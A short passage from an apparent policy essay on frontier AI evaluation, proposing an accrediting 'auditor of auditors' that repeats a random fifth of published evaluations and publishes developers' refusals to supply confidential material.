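Whichever proposal developers or governments adopt, somebody has to check the evaluators' work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors. This body could begin by repeating randomly chosen evaluations. Repeating a fifth of the 519 evaluations in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, the share used in Gujarat, would have taken about 104 tests, fewer than outside organisations had already run. Some would have needed confidential material,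 and if a developer had refused to provide it, the refusal could have been published next to its score.
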